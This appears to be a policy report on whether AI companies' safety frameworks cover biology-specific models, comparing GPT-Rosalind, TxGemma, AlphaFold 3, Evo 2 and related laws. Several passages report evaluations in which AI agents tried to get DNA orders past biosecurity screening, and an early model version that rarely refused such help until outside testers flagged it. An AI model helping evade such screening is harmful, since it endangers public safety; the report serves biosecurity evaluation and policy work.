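In each problem of the protein test, the model gets five very similar proteins aimed at the same spot on a target protein and has to identify which bind to it. AlphaFold 2 had scored all five as likely to bind, but only one did in the laboratory. OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 the predicted structures, a computer and a web browser, but didn't tell it how many of the five bound.

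Picking one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI set its threshold for concern at 50%, because a biology project has many steps and the errors compound. For example, if a project needed four steps in a row to succeed with no retries, a 20% success rate at each step would give it about a 1 in 600 chance, and a 50% rate would give it a 1 in 16 chance. OpenAI only hypothesizes that danger rises sharply around this level, and the argument would support 40% or 60% about as well.

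OpenAI used AlphaFold 2's scores to make the problems hard, so that the test would measure only what GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could add to existing tools. That makes sense for assessing GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but the more a specialist model can do by itself, the less this kind of test will detect.

The DNA test compares the model with Ledidi, a free program that improves a DNA sequence step by step. OpenAI chose 11 proteins that help switch genes on or off. For each protein, it gave the model 50 random stretches of DNA to redesign so that the protein would bind to them as strongly as possible. Specialist models then scored the designs. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short of the threshold, which was beating Ledidi 80% of the time.

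This tests marginal risk, since a general model that can't reliably outperform a free program adds little for someone who already has the program. But nobody had to assess Ledidi under a safety framework before releasing it.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on October 30, keeps the four tests of laboratory knowledge but replaces the protein-binding and DNA tests with four new ones. One involves the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and another concerns how coronaviruses enter cells. Researchers build specialist models for similar problems, so a company could probably adapt some of the new tests for its own protein model.

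### Trusted access instead of real-time blocking

OpenAI's more widely available flagship models have automated monitors that can block a dangerous answer before the user sees it. OpenAI didn't use this real-time blocking for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, whose main safeguard is that OpenAI chooses who can use it.

An organization must show that it does legitimate research with a public benefit and has good security and oversight. OpenAI also runs business verification on applicants outside government. Approved customers must limit the model to staff who need it, remove access when staff no longer need it, and guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI monitors for misuse and can restrict or revoke a customer's access.

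This is much stricter than Google DeepMind's process for the AlphaFold 3 weights, and OpenAI can enforce its terms because it keeps the weights of GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

There is a good case for dropping the real-time monitors, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask about the same virus, and a monitor that checks only the question would block both. Without them, though, a dishonest employee at an approved company might get a harmful answer before anyone at OpenAI noticed. How closely OpenAI can review a customer's activity depends on how the customer has set up the model and what information OpenAI receives.

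The vetting has to work for a growing number of users. GPT-Rosalind was at first available only to approved enterprise customers in the United States. It left research preview on September 11, 2026, and OpenAI now offers the latest version to eligible organizations worldwide, though each still needs approval. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible university laboratories. These may be harder to vet than drug companies because students and visiting researchers come and go.

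### GPT-4b micro had no published assessment

GPT-4b micro also began as a general model, a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025). Scientists at Retro Biosciences, a startup working on aging, used it to redesign proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells.

GPT-4b micro was a useful biological design tool. For one protein, more than 30% of the model's suggestions worked better than the natural version, whereas traditional screens usually have hit rates below 10%. The suggestions differed from the natural protein at more than 100 of its 317 amino acids on average.

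OpenAI didn't mention the Preparedness Framework or any biological risk assessment in its announcement, and it doesn't appear to have published a system card for GPT-4b micro. It may have decided that the model had no plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold. It may also not have counted work with a single partner as a deployment, since it said the model was for research and "not broadly available".

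Either reason would be defensible. Retro was redesigning human proteins for medical use, and the laboratory results date from early 2025, before OpenAI treated any model as High for biology. A small model trained mainly on protein sequences may also have lost much of GPT-4o's ability to explain laboratory work.

Still, OpenAI later tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its general-purpose biology assistant, on recognizing which designed proteins would bind. That task is arguably closer to what GPT-4b micro, OpenAI's protein-design model, was for. OpenAI hasn't published comparable results for GPT-4b micro, so outsiders know less about that model's protein-design risks than about GPT-Rosalind-5.5's.

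### Google's biology models built on Gemma

Gemma is Google's family of small general models with openly available weights. Google has used Gemma 2 as the starting point for at least two biology models.

*Introducing TxGemma* (Azizi, 2025) announced the first of them on March 25, 2025, as a set of open models for developing drugs. The models predict, for example, whether a drug will reach the brain or whether a clinical trial will lead to approval. According to Google's *Model documentation* for TxGemma, they matched or beat the best existing results on 50 of 66 tasks and beat specialist models on 26. The two larger sizes also come in a version that can hold a conversation and explain its predictions.

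C2S-Scale, which Google built with Yale University, came out that October. It represents gene activity in a cell as a sentence that lists the genes from most to least active. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes using the model to search more than 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumors more visible to the immune system only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model picked out silmitasertib. In laboratory tests on human cells, combining the drug with a low dose of the immune signal increased the relevant marker by roughly 50%.

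Neither model seems to have a published framework assessment. Google describes TxGemma's uses and limitations but doesn't cover chemical or biological misuse. The *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card*, from the Yale laboratory vandijklab, also describes uses and limitations, such as that the model may do badly on unfamiliar cell types, but doesn't discuss safety. The license for C2S-Scale's weights allows commercial use.

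Google DeepMind's framework was in force when both models came out, but the editions at the time didn't define a frontier model. The current definition would almost certainly exclude them, because they would presumably count as versions of Gemma 2, whose general ability was far below Gemini's when the two models came out.

Treating an adapted model as a version of the original makes sense if the later training changes little, but these models had a lot of extra training. TxGemma's data included over 15 million data points about drugs and biology, and C2S-Scale was trained on data from more than 57 million human and mouse cells. Any tests Google ran on Gemma 2 itself couldn't have measured what the models learned from that data.

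C2S-Scale is probably harmless, because predicting how human and mouse cells behave is far removed from making a weapon. TxGemma needs more scrutiny, because researchers have used another drug-discovery model to find toxic molecules. TxGemma's small size and public training data suggest that a review would have cleared it, but the review needed to happen before release, because anyone can now download and adapt the model.

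### Similar uses, different obligations

The table compares these models with AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind trained from scratch.

| Model | Starting point | Who can use it | Published framework assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Organizations that OpenAI approves | Yes, High for biology and chemistry |
| GPT-4b micro | A small version of GPT-4o | OpenAI and a research partner | None found |
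| TxGemma | Gemma 2 | Anyone who accepts Google's terms | None found |
| C2S-Scale | Gemma 2 | Anyone | None found |
| AlphaGenome | None | Non-commercial users who accept the terms | None found |

A chemist could use either GPT-Rosalind-5.5 or TxGemma to predict how a candidate drug will behave in the body. OpenAI had to test GPT-Rosalind-5.5, decide whether it reached a danger threshold and get its safeguards approved. Google's framework allowed it to release TxGemma without taking any of these steps.

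Some of this difference is justified. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 can also plan an experiment and help work out why it failed, and these general abilities account for much of the concern about AI and biological weapons. But they don't justify reviewing GPT-Rosalind-5.5's ability to predict a drug's properties and not TxGemma's, especially since OpenAI can monitor its model and Google can't monitor copies of TxGemma on other people's computers.

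How a company builds a model matters most under Google DeepMind's framework. A genome model made by training Gemini on DNA would probably be in scope, but one with the same scientific abilities trained from scratch would not. OpenAI's framework could cover a dangerous model built either way, if staff saw the danger in advance.

There is no sign that any company has chosen a design to avoid its framework. Engineers have better reasons to train a model from scratch, such as cost and accuracy. But a change in how a model is built could bring it under a framework or take it out, even if what the model can do in biology stays the same.

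### When a general model runs a scientific one

A general model can do specialist work without biology training if it can use specialist software. Google has demonstrated Gemini 2 using TxGemma as a tool. The user makes a request in ordinary language, and Gemini calls TxGemma when needed, puts the question into the right format, and uses the answer in its next step. Google DeepMind's framework covers Gemini but not TxGemma, although the user sees a single system.

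OpenAI has made this kind of setup widely available. Its free life-sciences plugin gives models access to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools. All users can combine the plugin with OpenAI's mainline models, but only approved organizations can use it with GPT-Rosalind. The announcement doesn't describe a separate risk assessment for the plugin.

A framework can apply to the whole system. OpenAI's July 2025 *ChatGPT agent System Card* covers a product that could browse the web and run code, and the company treated the launch as High capability in biology. Google DeepMind's testers also try to give a model the tools that outside users would probably add.

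This kind of testing could bring a scientific model under review indirectly, even if it isn't a frontier model itself. Suppose testers connected Gemini to a protein-design model and found that the pair could provide enough help to reach the CBRN threshold, although Gemini alone could not. The framework would presumably treat this as a capability of Gemini. Google DeepMind would then need safeguards before releasing Gemini, such as training it to refuse certain requests or stopping it from calling the protein-design model.

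This works only if the testers choose the right tools. A company with dozens of scientific models might test Gemini with a web browser and some standard biology software, but not with the scientific model most relevant to the risk.

### How well agents use biological tools

General models set up as agents can already handle a fair amount of biology software, although they are less reliable with specialist models.

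*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, writing code for a laboratory robot, and getting a DNA order past safety screening. Experienced biologists who could program also tried the tasks, with up to five hours for each. Their average scores were between 20% and 33%. Liu and colleagues report that all the models beat the median expert on all three tasks, although three of them refused every attempt at the screening task. Some models got perfect scores on the first two tasks.

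The agents did worst on the screening task, which has no published method to follow. In a separate laboratory experiment, an older OpenAI model wrote working instructions for a real robot, while a person passed on error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly all three times. AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic use ABC-Bench to test their models before release.

The tools in ABC-Bench included a programming language, web search and a program for comparing DNA sequences, but no scientific AI models like AlphaGenome or Evo 2. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that agents can do computer-based biology, but weaker evidence that they can operate specialist models.

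*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, tested that more directly. Many of the seven general models scored around 80% on choosing a tool for a stated function, but all did worse when they had to work out which tool a realistic project needed. The researchers then had agents try simple tasks with ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's protein model, and EVEscape, which predicts how viruses might evade the immune system. The agents could operate both, but most didn't succeed every time, and mishandling data was a common cause of failure.

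Giving the agents more biological information didn't reliably help. An expert might therefore struggle to guide an agent through a tool the expert could operate alone. Lee and colleagues tested only the early stages of using these tools, so the results don't show whether an agent could design something dangerous. They called for more targeted tests of this risk.

Outside testing of the general model can still be useful. The nonprofit SecureBio tested OpenAI's latest flagship model before its launch in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version, with some of its outer safeguards switched off, rarely refused to help get DNA past screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. Versions with the full safeguards had always refused. There is no public sign that outside testers had a similar chance to find problems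 in AlphaGenome before Google DeepMind released its weights.

### What testing the pair would miss

If Google DeepMind trained Gemini to refuse dangerous requests involving a protein-design model, anyone who had that model's weights could still run it without Gemini. Experts are the most able to do this and have the least need for an assistant. Safeguards on a general model therefore work better against novices than against experts, who could get the most out of a scientific model.

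A novice could also choose a different assistant. In Lee and colleagues' study, the leading models with private weights often refused or had their answers blocked, particularly when a task involved viral proteins. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, which have downloadable weights, rarely refused. If someone paired one of these with a downloaded genome model, neither company's safeguards would have much effect.

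Another problem is that releasing a new genome model wouldn't oblige Google DeepMind to test Gemini again, even if the two were much more capable together. The company released AlphaGenome 2 in November 2026, several weeks after the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, and people can use AlphaGenome 2 with a version of Gemini that the company tested before AlphaGenome 2 came out.

General models may also learn to build specialist tools. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, an exploratory test in which the model has to develop new methods for predicting things like protein stability and gene regulation. OpenAI grades the methods on accuracy and novelty. This falls well within the framework, because the general model develops the methods. If a general model became good at this, withholding a specialist model such as AlphaProteo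 would be less effective, since users could ask the general model to make a substitute.

### The industry's own account of the problem

The companies know about this gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from July 2026, argues that agents and biological tools may together have capabilities that testers would miss by testing each alone. It describes two main risks. Agents could help people with less expertise use existing tools, and they could help experts design more advanced threats than either could alone.

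The Forum recommends testing the two together, including whether an agent can recreate a restricted tool from published papers or restore abilities that a developer removed for safety. It also wants companies to monitor what an agent does with its tools, because a harmful project might be split into many steps that each look innocent. It warns that safeguards inside a biological tool probably won't be enough, since agents may bypass or disable them.

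The brief says less about companies' duties for the biological tools themselves. It says frontier AI developers aren't in a position to monitor "the broader ecosystem of biological tools" and should focus on how their agents use them. That is fair for OpenAI, which can't control what a university releases, but less convincing for Google and Microsoft, two of the Forum's founders, because they make some of these tools. The Forum lists frontier AI developers and biological tool developers as separate groups that should work together, although Google DeepMind belongs to both.

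Google DeepMind made a similar division in its bioresilience statement that month. It described a four-step safety process of threat modeling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring for "our models, like Gemini". That phrase could include scientific models, but the company mentioned them only as tools for defending against disease.

Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios at the time that the company hadn't reached a critical capability level and wouldn't launch a model that had reached one without suitable safeguards. She was citing the evaluations Google runs during development. Since the framework requires these evaluations only for frontier models, outsiders can't learn much about AlphaGenome from her assurance.

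Google DeepMind is also exploring how technologies like AlphaGenome could help detect and characterize pathogens from their DNA, which could be very useful in an outbreak. But the best argument that AlphaGenome needed little review is that Google DeepMind trained it only on human and mouse data. A version that could characterize pathogens would need a different argument.

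## Would any scientific model reach the frameworks' danger thresholds?

Probably none of the companies' current scientific models would reach Google DeepMind's main threshold for chemical and biological weapons, although nobody has published a test that confirms this. AlphaFold 3 seems far below it. Models that generate new DNA sequences, such as Evo 2, are closer, but the public evidence suggests that they still add little to anyone's ability to cause a large-scale disaster.

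The threshold also fits these models poorly. It concerns people with limited resources, while scientific models mostly help specialists. Its baseline differs from the one Google DeepMind used when it reviewed AlphaFold 3. A future design model could be dangerous without reaching the threshold, or reach it while being no more dangerous than tools that anyone can download.

### What the thresholds say

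Google DeepMind has one Critical Capability Level for these weapons, called CBRN uplift level 1. To reach it, a model must give "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in "reference scenarios", and this must lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The lower Tracked Capability Level has the same actors and scenarios but requires a "material risk" of attacks whose harm could be "significant but not severe".

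The framework doesn't define "low to medium resourced". The phrase would exclude a state weapons program, but it would presumably include a trained virologist with a small laboratory, because it refers to resources rather than skill. Google DeepMind says the people likely to gain the most from such a model are unlikely to pose a serious threat of stealing it, which suggests the company has individuals and small groups in mind.

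The company draws the reference scenarios from its threat modeling, and the framework doesn't list them. That omission matters more for a scientific model than for Gemini, because if every scenario involves a person asking for advice, a model that only reads DNA would give no uplift in any of them, whatever else it could do.

In the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale", "severe scale" could describe either the attack or the added expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, it would add 20 expected deaths a year. That model might well reach the threshold if "severe scale" describes the attack, but 20 deaths may be too few if it describes the added expected harm. The framework doesn't specify which reading is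 right or give a figure for severe harm.

On either reading, a model can add expected harm by making attacks more likely or more severe. The wording could therefore cover a design tool that makes an attack deadlier but no easier, as long as someone with modest resources could use it.

A footnote sets the baseline for all the misuse thresholds, which is a world without generative AI.

### AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 against each part

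Evo 2 is the better design model to compare with AlphaFold 3 because its developers and others have looked for dangerous abilities and published what they found. It is not a Google model, so the framework could never apply to it. AlphaProteo would be the natural comparison, since Google DeepMind built both it and AlphaFold 3, but too little is public about its hazards.

The verdicts in the table are judgments from public evidence, not test results.

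| Part of the threshold | AlphaFold 3 | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low to medium resourced actors | Trained biologists, including some with modest means | Biologists who can program, including some with modest means |
| Reference scenarios | Relevant if knowing how molecules bind is what holds the attacker back | Relevant if the scenario involves a new or altered virus |
| Additional expected harm | Very small, since most of the work remains | Small, though further training can restore some missing abilities |
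| Baseline without generative AI | AlphaFold 2 and structures solved by experiment | Conventional genetic engineering and older software |
| Critical Capability Level | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Tracked Capability Level | Unlikely | Probably not, but the evidence is thin |

AlphaFold 3 is best at predicting molecular structures, which is rarely the hardest step for an attacker. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a skeptical review of the field, cites several studies in which AlphaFold's predictions worked less well than experimental structures for finding drugs by computer. It also quotes structural biologists who said that such models "know almost nothing about physics and chemistry". Those studies tested AlphaFold 2, and one of the complaints no longer applies to AlphaFold 3, which can model small molecules and ions. But even with a perfect structure,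 an attacker would still have to make, test and deliver a weapon.

AlphaFold 3 could most plausibly contribute to serious harm by sorting candidates from a separate design tool, and a framework assessment could test the two together.

Evo 2 is a harder case because it can write whole genomes, and some of its designs for viruses that infect bacteria have worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues report, however, that its output often lacks the large-scale organization of natural genomes and that the working viruses stayed fairly close to known ones. They also found no published case of a new human pathogen designed by AI and confirmed to work in a laboratory. A dangerous pathogen would need several properties at once, such as the ability to spread and to survive the immune system.

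According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers later trained Evo 2 on data from the kind of human viruses that its developers had left out, which gave it a modest ability to predict how some variants behave. Predicting how variants behave is different from designing them. Still, anyone assessing a downloadable model against the threshold would have to test what it can do after this kind of retraining, because testing Evo 2 only as released would make it look safer than it is.

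#### How sure a company needs to be

The companies have taken precautions with general models before they had proof that a model had reached a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without "definitive evidence". Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the relevant level.

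By that standard, a company would need grounds for ruling out the threshold before it could clear a scientific model, not just grounds for thinking the model unlikely to reach it. For AlphaFold 3, a few pages of argument would probably be enough. For a strong protein or genome design model, the company would need tests, and even then it might not be able to rule out the lower threshold.

### Two baselines, two answers

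Google DeepMind cleared AlphaFold 3 in 2024 by comparing it with other structure predictors. But the threshold depends on how much a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, and a model can easily pass DeepMind's comparison while adding a lot by that measure.

In a hypothetical case, a harmful project has a 2% chance of success with tools that predate generative AI, a 5% chance with the structure predictors already on the market, and a 5.2% chance with a new one. Compared with its rivals, the new model adds 0.2 percentage points, which a reviewer could reasonably call immaterial. Compared with a world without generative AI, it adds 3.2 points and more than doubles the chance of success.

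Comparing each model with its rivals also misses gradual change. Fifteen successive releases that each added 0.2 points would raise the chance by 3 points, yet each would pass.

The narrower comparison is useful because it measures what a release decision can change. Withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already use an equally good one. The framework's baseline is better for noticing that a whole type of model has become dangerous, which is presumably why Google DeepMind uses it to decide when a model needs closer attention.

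That baseline is awkward to apply to scientific models, though. AlphaFold 3 produces structures by diffusion, the method behind many image generators, so it is arguably generative AI. Its closest competitors, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, work similarly and would also drop out of the baseline. AlphaFold 2 isn't normally called generative, so it would stay in. The assessment would then measure how much AlphaFold 3 improves on AlphaFold 2, mainly in predicting how proteins bind to other molecules. That gap is larger than the one the 2024 reviewers considered, but the improvement would probably still contribute little to a weapon.

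AlphaGenome predicts rather than generates, so a world without generative AI would still contain it. Read literally, the wording means AlphaGenome could never provide any uplift, because it is already part of the baseline. Google DeepMind surely didn't intend this. A workable baseline for scientific models would have to specify either the tools it excludes or a date.

### The framework's allowances

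Reaching a threshold wouldn't necessarily stop a release, because reviewers at Google DeepMind can consider how much risk the release would add. If another company's public model has reached the same level with weaker protection, the framework treats Google's release as "less likely to materially increase risk". This applies to both the critical and tracked levels.

Under the allowance for open weights, Google DeepMind would still have to find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable, even if it judged that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweighed the risks. Since it couldn't monitor a downloaded model, it would have to rely mostly on checking users in advance or on the argument that similar models are already available.

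Developers can nearly always make that argument in biology. Most scientific models have no safeguards at all, so a company with a new protein designer could usually point to a fairly similar model with weaker safeguards. The argument may be correct each time, but every release that relies on it gives the next developer another unprotected model to cite.

If AlphaFold 3 had somehow reached the tracked level before Google DeepMind released its weights, the company could have pointed to Chai-1, which anyone could already download, and probably would have released the weights anyway. But it would first have had to determine how dangerous the model was, whereas in the actual review the main finding on risk was the comparison with other tools.

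### Do the thresholds overlook experts?

Most of the frameworks' biological thresholds reflect a worry that chatbots might let someone with little training do what used to take years of study. OpenAI's "High" threshold, for instance, concerns novices who want to create known threats. Scientific models pose nearly the opposite problem, because novices can hardly use them but experts might use them to create new threats.

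The Frontier Model Forum describes these two effects as lowering barriers to entry and raising the ceiling of harm. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, makes a similar distinction and warns that policies designed for chatbots may do little about tools that "make more deadly attacks possible". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the new organisms people fear most would require specialist design tools, but that the line between these tools and language models is starting to blur.

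Google DeepMind's threshold is based on people's resources, so it doesn't exclude experts. But a model that mainly helped a well-funded program could not reach it, however much help it gave. The company has since dropped its expert threshold, which would have been the obvious one for a scientific model.

Other companies have kept a similar threshold. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers experts who develop highly dangerous new threats. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes G42's threshold, which a model reaches if it either enables someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon or helps design new weapons with "substantially greater potential for damage". The second criterion doesn't specify who the user is, so a reviewer could apply it to Evo 2 without considering whether a novice could operate the model.

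There is some evidence that skilled users are a real concern. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that, between December and August, Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic linked significant research of this kind to "state actors of concern" who routinely get around its access controls. It did not take the cases as a sign that an attack was imminent, and they involved Claude rather than a scientific model. But the users were not the untrained individuals most thresholds describe.

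#### The reply that experts have easier options

A skeptic would answer that the thresholds focus on novices for good reason. An expert who can build a designed pathogen can also work with a natural one, which is already known to work. Computer designs often fail, as Bengio and colleagues note, so someone relying on them needs a laboratory and repeated rounds of testing, each of which costs money and risks discovery.

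*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that carrying out a dangerous design is much harder than describing one, and that a lack of laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials to make a harmful pathogen. A tool that helps only those people has far fewer potential misusers than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

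National security specialists mostly share this view of the priorities. Bettelheim and Owens describe a September survey in which the Institute for Security and Technology questioned more than 100 of them. Seventy percent thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of biological weapons, or will within two or three years, and they saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states.

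The reply is convincing about current models and most attackers, but weaker about what a better design tool might do. Laboratory barriers hold back novices much more than experts, who already have the skills. Easier options matter less to someone who wants an effect that known pathogens can't produce. A small number of possible misusers is less reassuring when each could do more damage. Chan and colleagues argue that well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms, because they start from a high level, but that even modest gains could matter more in absolute terms.

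Google DeepMind's focus on people with limited resources is reasonable for Gemini, but it leaves out some of the people most able to use a scientific model.

### Independent ratings of biological tools

In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, the most detailed public attempt to rank these models by danger. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains how the researchers built it.

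They divided the field into eight categories, including protein engineering, genome design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested 196 more, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107.) They shortlisted 367 that might be at the leading edge of their category, then chose 57 for close assessment. They scored each tool on how useful its abilities would be for misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

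The results for the 57 were as follows.

| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* says that several of the red tools can, for example, predict which mutations might help a pandemic virus evade immunity. Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source. According to Chan and colleagues, the researchers found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's abilities were and how hard it was to obtain, which suggests that developers weren't restricting tools according to their danger.

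The researchers picked the 57 tools because they were among the most advanced, so the figures don't show that nearly a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous. The ratings are also a way of choosing which tools to examine further. Zakaria lists hands-on evaluations and red-teaming of the priority tools as urgent next steps.

A red rating also doesn't mean that a tool would reach a framework threshold. The index score depends partly on availability, so a private model like AlphaProteo would score lower than an identical one that anyone could download. Google DeepMind's thresholds are based on what a model can do before any safeguards, so both models would get the same result.

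#### Has anyone rated a company's model as high risk?

No public rating identifies a frontier company's scientific model as high risk. The index doesn't show whether any of them is, because it doesn't name the 57 tools. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a deliberate choice to avoid giving attackers a list of tools to seek out. It adds that protein engineering had more tools needing immediate action than any other category. AlphaProteo, ESM-2 and La-Proteina are protein engineering models, but so are hundreds of others, and there is no way to tell whether the index covers any of the three.

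Bengio and colleagues mention AlphaProteo twice, once as a tool that can design new proteins and once as an example of restricted access. They don't say it is dangerous.

The only company models with a public "High" rating for biology are general models or, like GPT-Rosalind, versions of them. The companies gave those ratings themselves, under frameworks that they don't seem to have applied to their other scientific models. The ratings don't show that general models are more dangerous, because the companies haven't published threshold assessments for the other scientific models.

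### How many tools have safeguards

In an earlier Epoch AI survey, which Bengio and colleagues cite, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Epoch AI's second survey to count safeguards is its April 2026 database of 1,196 models.

To build the database, Epoch AI searched for scientific papers and got about 34,000 results. Language models then discarded the irrelevant ones and extracted details from the rest. Researchers checked 72 notable models by hand, along with every entry that reported a safeguard. This method would miss a company's unpublished models, and a developer that took precautions without writing about them would count as having none.

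Only 3.2% of the models had a documented safeguard, and more than half of those were frontier language models. Among the language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other biological models, or about 17 models. Roughly two-thirds of these relied on safety training after the main training run, and about a third had dangerous data filtered out. Epoch AI didn't judge whether any of the safeguards worked.

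The two surveys covered different sets of models, so the 3% and 3.2% figures don't show a trend. The other 97% or so of models aren't necessarily unsafe. A program that predicts whether a drug will dissolve probably needs no safeguard, and even among the most advanced tools in the risk index, about half needed no immediate action.

The 1.4% figure could be adequate if developers protected the riskiest models first, but most of the red tools were fully open source, and fully open tools are the hardest to protect. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and other universities made a similar complaint this year, that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments that other areas of life science would require.

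### What current tests can't show

Researchers can't test the danger most directly, by using a model to build a weapon, because doing so could break national laws and the Biological Weapons Convention, even if the purpose was to measure the risk. They instead test harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to guess how well the results apply to real weapons. They may also have to keep results secret because governments classify them or because publishing them could help an attacker. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the danger.

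The choice of stand-in makes a large difference. Chan and colleagues describe a randomized study of 153 people in which language models didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In another study, which used computer-based tasks, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares several companies' tests and finds the same pattern, with general models giving a great deal of help with information, substantial help with design, and little or uncertain help with carrying out a whole project.

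There is even less evidence of this kind about scientific models. Anthropic has run trials that measure how much Claude improves experts' written plans. The improvement rose from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's preset threshold of two. A company could run a similar trial comparing biologists with and without a protein-design model, but nobody appears to have published one. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues noted in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that the few human studies available to them tested language models, and that no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

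Automated tests are cheaper, but a high score can overstate a model's ability. Chan and colleagues warn that a model can pass some DNA tests using simple statistical features, such as sequence length, without having learned what the DNA does. Similar questions may also have appeared in the model's training data. A low score can understate what a downloadable model could do, since someone can train it further after the test.

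Testers also haven't agreed on what to look for. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued in 2024 that the threats from biological tools weren't yet understood well enough to decide which models to evaluate. One tool might help someone design a more dangerous biological agent, and another might reduce how much testing it needed. Neither would cause harm by itself, and most evaluations examine one tool at a time.

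Pannu and colleagues suggest starting with the worst outcomes by testing for abilities that could help create a pathogen that spreads and causes a pandemic. They would look for those abilities in general rather than check a list of known pathogens. Only one of their examples of worrying AI capabilities had been fully demonstrated in the laboratory. A reviewer following this approach could clear MatterGen or AlphaFold 3 fairly quickly and spend most of the time on models trained on data from viruses.

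## Does the law require frameworks to cover scientific models?

No American or European law clearly requires a company's safety framework to cover a scientific model. California and New York legally require frameworks, but only for general models trained with enormous computing power. The largest biology models used far less and probably wouldn't count as general under those laws anyway. A 2023 US executive order singled out biological models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

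### How a voluntary promise became a duty

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies mainly to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model.

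Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The fine is tiny for a company like Google, but before the law passed, companies had no legal duty to follow their frameworks and mostly risked bad publicity if they ignored them.

The framework has to apply to the company's frontier models, which the statute defines in two steps. The model must first be a "foundation model", which has to meet three conditions:

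- "Trained on a broad data set."
- "Designed for generality of output."
- "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks."

The model must also have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. This total includes any later training the developer adds to an existing foundation model. So if training GPT-5.5, the model underlying GPT-Rosalind-5.5, exceeded that threshold, OpenAI couldn't exempt GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by counting only the extra biology training.

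Isomorphic Labs' revenue counts toward Google's total because Alphabet controls both companies. But Isomorphic would have its own framework duties only if it trained a frontier model, and IsoDDE is very unlikely to be one.

New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original also had a training-cost threshold of $100 million, but the final version follows California's law on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

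New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's three conditions and computing threshold word for word. New York is stricter on penalties, with a maximum that rises to $3 million after a first violation, and on reporting, with 72 hours to report a serious safety incident compared with California's 15 days. The law also exempts academic AI research at New York's accredited colleges and universities. This exemption makes little difference as written, but it would matter a great deal if the law covered biology models, since universities build most of them.

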